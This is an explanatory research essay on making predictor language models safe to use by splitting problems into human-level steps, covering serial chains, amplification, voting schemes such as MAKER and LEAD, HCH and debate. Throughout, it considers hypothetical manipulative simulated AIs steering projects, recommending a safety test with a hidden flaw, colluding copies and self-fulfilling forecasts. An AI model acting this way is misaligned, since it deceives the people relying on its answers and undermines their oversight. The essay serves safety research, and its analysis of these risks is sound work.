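A user can also list possible next questions before reading the answer, then use the answer to pick one. The next prompt is then at least as plausible as the least plausible question on the list. With eight questions at each step, ten steps can follow any of about a billion paths, so a user can direct a project quite precisely with ordinary prompts. However, no step can use a detail the user did not anticipate. A manipulative answer could also steer the project by affecting which questions the user picks, so a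 bad early answer can still do harm.

### Passing on modest results

Hubinger and colleagues' example involves a year of research, but many intermediate results are much smaller. In the question tree about the azithromycin trial, one step might pass on the sentence "The comparison communities received a placebo". Anyone who had read the paper could have written that sentence, so including it in a later prompt does almost no harm.

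Suppose a prompt includes ten independent results from earlier steps, and there is still a 0.99 probability of no manipulative AI.

| Natural probability of each earlier result | Natural probability of all ten | Chance the next output is natural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9% |

The objection is therefore weak when the steps in a chain only involve reading, extracting and comparing material that people already have. Much of the work done with factored cognition is of this kind, including the work on medical trials.

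This concern is much stronger when the steps produce new knowledge. A researcher might make any one of twenty small advances in a week, but by the end of a chain of twenty, the prompt may contain twenty weeks of work that nobody has seen, and the small size of each advance no longer helps. The user can slow this buildup by giving each step only the one or two results it needs, preferably as suppositions. That doesn't work for a step that depends on all twenty advances. In that case, the user could do some of the linking themselves, for example by using the advances to arrive at a much narrower question that makes sense without them.

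The user could publish the results and wait for a new predictor trained on text that includes them. The results would then be part of the public record, and the user would no longer have to pretend that they exist. But the new predictor would still have to account for where they came from, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that every unusual action based on a predictor's advice makes the real world look a little stranger. They prefer a few such actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

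### Whether the predictor notices

Having a person rewrite an AI's answer removes the original prose, but some predictors may still recognise the AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognises them even after rewriting, while the other general models that Desai and colleagues compared did so only 30% to 80% of the time. The models treated openly stated themes and morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise facts and technical details as signs of human ones. A user who passes on a figure or a definition without the surrounding commentary therefore probably makes the AI source harder to detect.

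A false date is unreliable protection. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. Three of the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on the prose and four on the ideas, no more than when they read the same documents twice. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 29 verdicts on ideas from human to AI. Dates could still mislead a strong model when it relied on them. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose of AI-written versions of human ideas was normally 80%, but only 35% when it argued that a date showed the text was too old for AI to have written.

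Those models are assistants answering a direct question. Base models seem much worse at recognizing their own output. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024, hereafter *Inspection and Control*) found that the chat version of Llama 3 could distinguish its own output from human text, while the base model could barely distinguish its own output, or the chat version's, from human text.

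Laubrock also tested how models respond when the prompt says that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16, but the base models' answers moved by less than that, and most of the assistants' moved by more. If base models also underreact to the strangeness of a prompt, a serial chain would become dangerous more slowly than the formula predicts.

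Relying on this would be unwise, since base models contain more information about authorship than their answers reveal. Hubinger and colleagues list an open problem about how chaining prompts changes the probability a model gives to the words "this was written by an AI". Laubrock measured something very similar for single texts, but not for chains.

### Early answers that make later ones easier

Serial chains also have a problem unrelated to how believable the prompts are. Each answer affects the next question, which can't happen in a parallel split, so a model could give an early answer because it makes the later ones easy to predict. For example, if the first answer is that an experiment found nothing, the second can be a routine paragraph about the need for a larger sample. A surprising result would make the second answer much harder to predict.

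A model whose only goal is to predict the current text has no obvious reason to do this. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might anyway, either because it is uncertain which step of the chain it is working on or because it cooperates with the copies of itself that handle the other steps.

The model learned from text that its own predictions had never influenced, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for taking their influence into account. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If it predicts a fall and people sell because of the forecast, the price falls and the forecast comes true. A forecast of a rise might also have come true. A model that looks for self-fulfilling predictions is choosing between futures, and would favour whichever is easiest to predict. Since people won't act on a forecast that looks terrible, it would also favour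 futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast.

The worry is greatest if the chain runs for a long time, or if people act on the early answers before asking for the later ones. Jermyn warns about a stronger form of this problem, recursion, in which a predictor predicts people consulting it and so has to find an answer consistent with itself. Asking the predicted people never to use predictors doesn't fully solve this, because there would have to be some reason they ignored such a useful tool.

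### Training on the combined answers

Unlike the methods described so far, iterated amplification changes the predictor. The user splits a question into subquestions, combines the predictor's answers into a better answer, and trains the predictor to give that answer directly. The improved predictor then answers the subquestions in the next round.

Hubinger and colleagues see two problems with this. The first is that the model gets stronger evidence of an AI author, because an AI did write the text it is learning to predict. With a serial prompt, the model might fail to detect the signs that an AI wrote the earlier results.

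The second is that the model may start predicting the outcome of its own training, which can have more than one consistent answer. Suppose the subquestion for "Is this test reliable?" is whether informed people trust the test, and the subquestion for that is whether the test is reliable. If the model answers yes to both, the combined answers are also yes, so training confirms them. The same happens if it answers no to both.

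This can't happen if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the question it came from. The answers to the simplest questions then depend on no other answers, and they determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top. In practice, people don't always split questions this cleanly, and the splitting has to stop at some point. The answer the process settles on may then depend on how the earliest models happened to make their predictions.

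Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think amplification could conceivably work. A model that predicts the result of the amplification process produces what the process would have produced anyway, but faster. So if running the whole process is safe, predicting its result should be safe too.

This argument depends on the model predicting that result. It might instead predict a hostile AI pretending to take part in amplification. If any model in the sequence does this, later ones may include the hostile AI in their predictions, and the whole sequence goes wrong. Early predictions can also change the result they were meant to anticipate, as in the example of the reliable test. The argument shows that self-prediction isn't always harmful, but gives a user no way to check whether it is harmful in their case. Someone who relies on the human ceiling has good reason not to change the model's training.

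### Formats that suggest an AI author

Even a modest result can seem to come from an AI if the prompt looks like a conversation with a chatbot. People who chain prompts often make them look this way by labeling the parts as questions and answers, or as messages from a user and an assistant.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested how often small base models speak as an AI when asked about their inner life. Pythia-410M, whose training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, all of them accidental. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, whose training text probably included such transcripts, did so in 0.8% of continuations when the prompt was a plain question followed by "A:". About three quarters of OLMo's cases came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. A plain question-and-answer layout therefore rarely led OLMo to speak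 as an AI, even when the question was "Are you conscious?"

Labels that name an assistant have a much larger effect. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests formatted as messages from a user to an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The two newer base models often refused in the style of a chatbot. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT appeared. It also refused about half the requests, but in short, blunt statements.

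In a follow-up test in the comments on that post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt opened with a sentence about a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. The refusals don't prove that the model was predicting an AI author, since a human assistant would also refuse to help with a crime. One commenter observed that a model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

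Some of this comes from the training data. Commenters pointed out that the developers of Qwen2 trained its base version partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions with answers. Bill Yuchen Lin, who released a demo for chatting with base models, found that the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B often named OpenAI as its maker. A recent "base" model may therefore need less prompting to predict an assistant than Pythia did.

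These experiments give a user reason to avoid assistant labels, although none of them passed results along a chain, and sounding like an ordinary assistant is very different from being hostile. The user can instead put results in the forms people use to share them, such as the background section of a paper, a letter to a colleague or the data for an exercise.

### Choosing how to pass a result

The options below are listed roughly from safest to most dangerous. The order could change in a particular case, since a long, brilliant supposition may be stranger than a short continuation.

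| Way to pass results | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every step separate, and combine the answers by hand or with code | The natural probability of each prompt | Work that has to happen in sequence may be impossible |
| Let earlier answers choose between questions written in advance | Ordinary prompts, with some control over the direction of the work | Later steps lose the details, and a bad answer can steer them |
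| State facts that people already have | The details needed for reading, checking and comparing | Little, unless the prompt accumulates many unlikely facts or looks like a program's output |
| Give one new result as a supposition | The result itself, without claiming that anyone discovered it | A long or very impressive supposition still suggests an unusual author |
| Continue the same document with its dates in order | The full results and the order in which they appeared | A longer predicted period, and demands that add up |
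| Publish the results and ask a later predictor | A true public record that the results exist | Delay, and a real world that looks stranger to the new predictor |
| Present new research as already existing today | The full results and short predicted periods | A natural probability that collapses within a few steps |
| Train the predictor on the combined answers | Better answers from a single call | A model that expects AI authors, and several self-consistent answers |

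## Keeping small errors from ruining the whole

A chain of dependent steps can fail even when each step is very reliable. At 99.9% accuracy per step, ten steps all succeed about 99% of the time, but 1,000 steps do so only 37% of the time, and 10,000 almost never do. For all 1,000 steps to succeed 99% of the time, the error rate must be about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Parallel splits can be fragile too, depending on how the user combines the answers. The rule for the azithromycin trial made the overall answer no if even one paragraph seemed to show there was no placebo. If the predictor independently made that mistake on 1% of paragraphs, it would get a 60-paragraph paper wrong 45% of the time. Requiring two such paragraphs for a no would cut this to 12%.

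These figures use the error rate for steps with correct inputs, but the rate is much higher after the first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in long runs by AI agents, one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. So it helps to catch an error at the step where it happens, before later steps build on it.

### One move per call, with a vote on each

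The best-known attempt to do this is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

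MAKER has three parts:

1. **One step per call.** Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The reply gives the next move and the new position.
2. **Voting.** The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, and passes only that answer to the next step.
3. **Discarding suspicious replies.** If a reply is too long or in the wrong format, the system throws it away and asks again.

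To see how much the voting helps, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap every vote in it, we get an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same is true of every such pair, which gives:

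chance that a step comes out right = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance that all the steps are right is the chance that a single step is right, raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. With k = 3, the odds that the step is right are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. Even then, the expected number of errors in 1,048,575 steps is about 1.08, so the chance of having none is only 0.34. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for other values.

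| Accuracy of one vote | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.35 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 99% | about 0 | 0.34 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |
| 90% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.98 |

This reliability takes surprisingly few calls. A step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes, so at 99.9% accuracy and k = 3, the whole puzzle takes a little over three million calls. Raising k to 4 increases the calls per step by a third and is enough for a task about a thousand times as long. In general, k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × log s.

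The savings depend on keeping the steps small. If each call covered 1,000 moves, two replies would agree only if they matched on all 1,000. At 99% accuracy per move, hardly any reply would be completely right. By the paper's formula, the whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

### The run with 20 disks

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of steps to find which would be cheapest at the required reliability. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning mode, and set k to 3. More advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

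Discarding replies helped mostly by removing mistakes that tended to occur together. Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000, but the error rate rose to around 10% once a reply passed about 700 tokens. These long replies often repeated themselves after an early misreading. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. When the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more such steps. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of the excess.

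One step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read one list backwards. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two sample replies contained this illegal move but with the new position written differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. The right answer may have won partly because the wrong votes were split.

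Both wrong answers were in the correct format, so the filter let them through. A few lines of code that checked whether any disk sat on a smaller one would have rejected both. The researchers left out such help because they wanted to test the model alone, but someone doing real work should use it wherever possible.

### What made the puzzle easy to control

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. It alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can follow a known method for a million steps, which they distinguish from having the insight to find one.

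Each step also had one right answer in one form, so a program could compare answers exactly. This is rare outside puzzles. Two good experimental designs might share no sentences, and even two correct computer programs usually differ. According to *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples raised scores by only 2 points on a set of programming problems and by half a point on a test of calling software functions, partly because correct answers came in so many versions. A model could group answers that mean the same thing, but it can make mistakes in the grouping too.

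Finally, the errors were nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. But the test could easily have missed a step like number 10,241, because a random sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of including any particular step.

In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. This method solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers they tried and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but multiplication, like the Towers of Hanoi, splits neatly into simple steps.

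The run passes results along a million serial steps, but its prompts never get stranger, because each contains only one position of a common puzzle. The run uses GPT-4.1 mini, an assistant rather than a base model, so it doesn't directly test how a base model would behave.

### When voting makes a step worse

Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often, so it helps only if that answer is right. If a step is right 40% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, voting with k = 3 lowers its accuracy to 23%, and voting with k = 10 lowers it to below 2%.

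A right answer can still win with less than half the votes if no single wrong answer is more common. For example, if the right answer gets 40% of the votes and six wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer wins at least 91% of the time with k = 3.

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, comparing single answers with votes over 64 samples. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. These losses are not visible in average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.

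Agreement between samples didn't show which questions to leave out. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right about half the time for the first model and only 29% of the time for the second.

One such step can make a long chain fail. If 999 steps are each right 99.9% of the time and one is right 40% of the time, voting with k = 3 gives the chain a 23% chance of success, and adding votes lowers it. The average accuracy is 99.84%, and if every step had that accuracy, the same voting would make success almost certain.

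### Recovering from hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) report finding steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where equal numbers of red and blue checkers have to swap ends of a narrow board. Models got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was miscounting a long row of checkers of the same colour when writing out the new board. Because each call handled one move and had no memory of earlier ones, the system could not recover from such an error. The researchers call this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

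Their remedy, also called LEAD, gives the model slightly more to do when a step looks difficult:

1. Ask for the next move several times, usually as many times as there are checkers of each colour.
2. If all the replies agree, accept the move.
3. If they disagree, have the model write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
4. Discard any of these longer sequences that contradict the moves already made, and count each remaining one as a vote on the current move.
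5. Repeat until one answer is three votes ahead.

Starting earlier can make a model more accurate on a hard move. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward.

The table compares LEAD with voting on single moves, also with a three-vote lead. It shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

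| Model | Checkers of each colour | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 60% |

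With voting alone, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers and usually or always failed with 13, 15 or 17. A user who tested the method on one size could therefore badly misjudge how well it would work on the next.

Most of LEAD's gain came from combining sequences that started at different positions. Without that part, o4-mini's success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 0%. With it, but without looking beyond the current move, success was 28%. LEAD also used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting for o4-mini with 13 checkers, and about 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 with 17.

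A problem with the first stage caused part of that extra computation. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, all 16 or 17 replies often gave the same wrong move, and LEAD accepted it without looking ahead. The researchers had to raise the number of replies to 70 before they disagreed often enough. On a hard step, then, unanimous agreement among 16 or 17 replies is weak evidence that the move is right.

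The comparison isn't entirely fair to MAKER, because the voting method that Pushkin and Abbé tested doesn't discard suspicious replies. They doubt that discarding would catch confident, systematic errors. But in the Towers of Hanoi, MAKER's format check required all 20 disks to appear exactly once. A similar rule that counted the checkers would reject a board with one missing, which was o4-mini's typical error. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers so that the model doesn't have to copy long rows of identical letters. Someone splitting a real problem should find the step that fails most and change how it is written before adding more votes.

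A person could easily write LEAD's sequences of eight moves, so for a puzzle like this the remedy stays within the limit of what a human could produce. For research it might exceed that limit, if recovering from an error required extra context that included many new results.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated MAKER's result on an untidy task. The closest later test, Pai and Xian's *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), also used an exact calculation. It had an open model from OpenAI compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent calls to simple tools. On the better of two services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, 21 of them correctly, and another 71 runs never produced one, though some were abandoned development runs.

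In a harder version, separate calls to the model replaced the tools, with a vote among three samples for each calculation. The voting corrected most arithmetic errors. It did little when the model directing the work passed on a wrong number or skipped steps, since a skipped step left no calculation to vote on. Seven of the long runs, all unsuccessful, left out the same eight rounds of the calculation, numbers 40 to 47.

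Records of ordinary agent work suggest that this second kind of error matters more there. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents had worked together, mostly to answer research questions. The fault typically entered in the first fifth of the run, usually as a bad decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 56 runs, restoring an earlier state would have replayed the same faulty plan or policy. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

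For a split problem, this means errors in the plan need the most attention. If the plan for the azithromycin review omits the question of how many children left the trial, voting on every other question will make those answers very reliable but leave the review incomplete.

### Errors that all the samples share

Voting relies on a model's mistakes differing from one sample to the next. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), if the average correlation between errors is ρ, N votes are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3.

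Shared errors can cancel the benefit of voting. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5%. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots.

Letting a model reason first makes its remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models, each with its reasoning mode on and off. With the smaller model, two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across models and subjects. It also made errors much rarer, so it was still worth using. Althoubi then tried giving more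 weight to answers in which the model seemed confident, but found no case where this reliably beat a plain vote.

One response is to make the voters more different. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which might well have helped with a misread list. But *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving each voter a different reasoning strategy for competition mathematics and concluded that it didn't work. Using different models may not be enough either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

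Models sometimes have different weaknesses. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checkers Jumping were largely different for each model, so mixing models could help there. A user can test whether two voters have different weaknesses by giving them steps with known answers, counting how often both get the same step wrong, and comparing that with the rate expected by chance.

### An author that all the samples share

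The samples for a step usually come from the same prompt, so they also share its evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose the predictor independently imitates a manipulative AI in 1% of samples, and honest samples all give the right answer. With k = 3, the manipulative answer wins only about once in a million steps. Voting is then an excellent defence, as long as producing or reading a bad sample does no harm in itself. That condition matters in a project the size of the 20-disk puzzle, because even if the risk were one in a million per call, three million calls would include at least one manipulative sample about 95% of the time.

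If the prompt points to a manipulative author, voting gives no protection. When 70% of samples are manipulative and agree on an answer, that answer wins the vote 93% of the time. Extra votes also don't help if the predictor assigns all its probability to one author, because the samples are then all honest or all manipulative.

Open-ended questions are worse, because honest answers vary. Suppose a user asks which safety test to adopt. A manipulative author writes 30% of the samples and always recommends a test with a hidden flaw. The other 70% are honest but split evenly among seven reasonable tests, so each of those tests gets only 10% of the samples. With k = 3, the flawed test wins at least 79% of the time.

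Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow, separate calls make it much harder for models to collude. This is true of collusion that needs messages, but copies of one predictor given the same prompt can reach the same harmful answer without communicating, just as they can misread the same list.

A user therefore needs some checks that test the answer itself and so work whoever the predicted author is. Code can test whether a move is legal, a calculator can redo a sum, and a person can compare a claimed figure with the original paper. Such checks are hardest to find for advice on how to supervise AI, where a human reader may be the only check.

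## Whether the combined result can exceed human work

The limit to work a human could produce applies to each request separately. If a user combines the answers with code or by hand, the predictor doesn't produce the combined result, so that result doesn't have to look like human work. It could be better than anything people would have written, even though a person could have written every part. How likely this is depends on what "better" means.

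### Four meanings of superhuman

| Meaning | Can splitting supply it? | Is it above max human? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper | Yes | Not usually, since people could do the same work more slowly |
| More reliable | Yes, if mistakes differ between samples or something can check the steps | Not usually, since people can also vote and check each other |
| Broader than any one person | Yes, by predicting a different specialist for each step | No, since a group can include all the specialists |
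| Containing an insight no group of people would reach | Uncertain | Yes, by definition |

Max human is the most that any group could achieve without AI in a reasonable time. It is very high if the only obstacle is the amount of work. If each step takes ten minutes, a million steps would take one person about 83 working years, but 100 people could finish them in ten months. A billion steps would take 17,000 people five years.

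Hiring more people doesn't shorten serial work. If each of a million ten-minute steps needs the result of the one before, people would take 19 years, even working in shifts day and night. A model that needs five seconds per step would finish in 58 days. A serial chain could go beyond what people can do in five years, the period in Hubinger and colleagues' example, even if no step is above human level. But errors build up in such chains, and prompts become hard to believe outside tidy puzzles like MAKER's.

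This also limits the fourth meaning. If people can do every step, a large enough group with enough time would get the same result by following the same procedure. So if splitting produces an insight "no group would reach", that can only mean that no group would reach it in a reasonable time, or would ever organise itself in the way required.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) defines four standards for questions with definite answers by comparing a machine's error with different human errors. Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist each estimate one quantity about water and one about insects. The hydrologist's estimates are 1 too high for water and 7 too high for insects. The entomologist's are 5 too low for water and 1 too low for insects.

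| Standard | What the machine has to match | Mean squared error (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the two people's errors | 19 |
| Medium | The error of their averaged answers | 6.5 |
| Strong | The error of whichever person is better overall | 13 |
| Super-strong | The error of whichever person is better on each question | 1 |

A machine that averages the two answers beats both people, and one that sends each question to the right specialist matches even the super-strong standard. To get an error below 1, a machine would need to use something that neither person knows. Even then it might not be superhuman in the fourth sense, because the two people might have worked it out by talking to each other.

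### What a model can gain by imitating people

The best evidence that an imitator can outperform the people it learned from comes from the chess models in *Transcendence*, which averaged out the differing mistakes of weak players. The paper presents no evidence that this involves new abstract reasoning. If most weak players make the same mistake in a position, the move the model rates most likely will be that mistake. So this result supports the second meaning of superhuman, greater reliability, but has little bearing on the fourth.

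Cunningham describes several other ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, including specialisation. A model tends to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because people mostly write about what they know. This fails on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the least knowledgeable people write the most. Splitting a problem helps here, because the user can describe a suitable author for each step.

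A model can also combine what different people know. One of Cunningham's examples is writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which perhaps nobody could do unaided. Another is GPT-3 answering questions fairly well in Catalan, although only 0.02% of its training text was Catalan. It could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. Both examples combine knowledge that people already had separately, and a group with the right members could do the same.

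Cunningham offers a hypothetical case in which a predictor might exceed the human ceiling. Suppose it has learned from many astronomical records and has detected a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should predict an astronomer's answer, which would not account for the cycle. If the prompt instead begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should predict the observation itself, which depends on the planet's position rather than on anyone's theory.

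A person could write any single entry in an astronomical observation log, so a request for one stays within the human limit. A user could request thousands of entries separately, plot them and discover a cycle that no one knew about. This may be the clearest way for splitting to produce a new insight. It works only if the training data contains the pattern and the predictor has learned it, and the user would still have to check the predictions against real observations.

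People can also recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Splitting a problem can use the same ability by having some steps judge drafts from other steps. But choosing the best of many drafts is itself a demanding request, so part of the gain comes with higher simulation risk.

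In 2023, Cunningham could not find a clear question that a language model had answered correctly but no person could answer. Machines have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though those machines were not limited to imitating people.

### Christiano's case for HCH

Christiano hopes that HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could go much further than averaging. A person who makes partial progress can write it down and ask a copy to continue. The tree can therefore do roughly what one person could do by thinking for an extremely long time, as long as people can pass on their progress in writing. If it can do the work of one person, it can do the work of a team, and then of a company made of teams. A more powerful version also lets the copies write to a shared memory, where they can accumulate knowledge that no single copy has time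 to learn.

Supporters illustrate the value of more time with Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years, or about a hundred trillion steps of ten minutes. Nobody has seen what an ordinary person could do with that much time, so we shouldn't trust our sense that such a person could never prove the theorem.

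The argument is weak where it assumes that a less able person always needs a fixed multiple of the time. A chimpanzee presumably wouldn't prove the theorem in any number of years, so there is some level of ability below which more time doesn't help. Christiano thinks most people are above that level. But a person with only ten minutes and a page of notes might be below it, even if the same person with a lifetime would be above it.

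In Christiano's definitions, a policy is any way of answering questions, and amplifying it means letting it consult copies of itself. A better policy is reachable if it can be arrived at through a chain of improvements, where each new policy is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction is a dividing line between weaker and stronger policies that no amplification can cross. A single obstruction would be enough to stop progress, and many examples of successful splitting don't rule out one at a higher level of ability.

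Christiano was also less hopeful about versions that someone could build. He wrote in 2016 that a tree made from a predictor couldn't be more capable than the predictor, and probably wouldn't fully match it. This is less discouraging for someone using the human ceiling, because they are only trying to beat the best answer that is safe to ask for in one request, rather than the best answer the predictor could give to any prompt.

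### What a limited judge can reach

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, gives a precise version of the case for large trees. Suppose we want to know whether the player to move in a 40-move board game can force a win. A person can't see that far ahead, but can list the legal moves and ask a helper about each resulting position. Each helper does the same until the game is over, when anyone can tell who won. Working back from there, each person can answer the question they were asked, because a player can force a win if at least one move leaves the opponent unable to force one.

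Each step is easy and the answer at the top of the tree is perfect, but with 30 legal moves at each turn, the tree has about 10⁵⁹ final positions, too many for anyone to ever evaluate.

In debate, a related scheme that avoids most of this work, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In the board game, one debater claims a win and names a move, the other names the best reply, and they alternate until the game ends. The judge follows a single line of 40 moves and sees who won. If both debaters play perfectly, the result shows who could have forced a win from the start.

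Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the general result in 2018. They assumed that the amount of computation the judge can do grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

- A judge who reads one expert's written answer can settle the questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them.
- A judge who watches two perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer could solve with a similarly modest amount of memory, however long it took.

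Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. A tree of helpers like the one for the board game also reaches PSPACE, if each helper is as limited as the judge.

So people with limited ability can, in principle, settle questions far beyond what they could answer alone. The assumptions are demanding, though:

- **The question splits exactly.** The rules of a game determine what to ask next and how to combine the answers. Research questions seldom come with such rules.
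- **Nobody makes mistakes.** If each of 30 helpers has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a winning move, someone who in fact has no winning move will think they have one 26% of the time. The same can happen at every level.
- **Somebody supplies the missing power.** The tree needs an impossible number of helpers. Debate needs few steps but perfect debaters.

The last assumption matters most for the limit to human-level work, because debate gets its strength from debaters who know the best move without searching the tree. A prompt for such a debater would ask for superhuman work. A user who stays within the limit has to use either human-level debaters, for whom the result guarantees nothing, or a larger tree. The theory therefore shows that human-level steps don't rule out a superhuman result, but it doesn't show that producing one this way is practical.

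### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how a tree of limited people would acquire a concept that none of them has time to learn. His example was a group of workers who know arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and are replaced by fresh copies after that day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus to account for how steeply errors curve. A simple metaphor won't convey the idea well enough for the workers to design with it, and none of them is there long enough to learn the mathematics.

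Yudkowsky thought the workers would either never succeed or succeed by blindly carrying out the steps of a program that understands calculus when they don't. In the second case the tree is capable, but nobody in it can tell whether it is doing something good. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room produces fluent Chinese answers by following written rules, though he knows no Chinese. The man can't use the room to express his own taste in restaurants.

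Christiano replied that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He thought the disagreement was mainly about how far thinking can be split, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. He also accepted that good intentions don't automatically pass from the parts to the whole. He planned to avoid the kinds of optimisation that cause trouble, and agreed that the plan would have failed if the workers carried out a harmful optimisation without understanding it.

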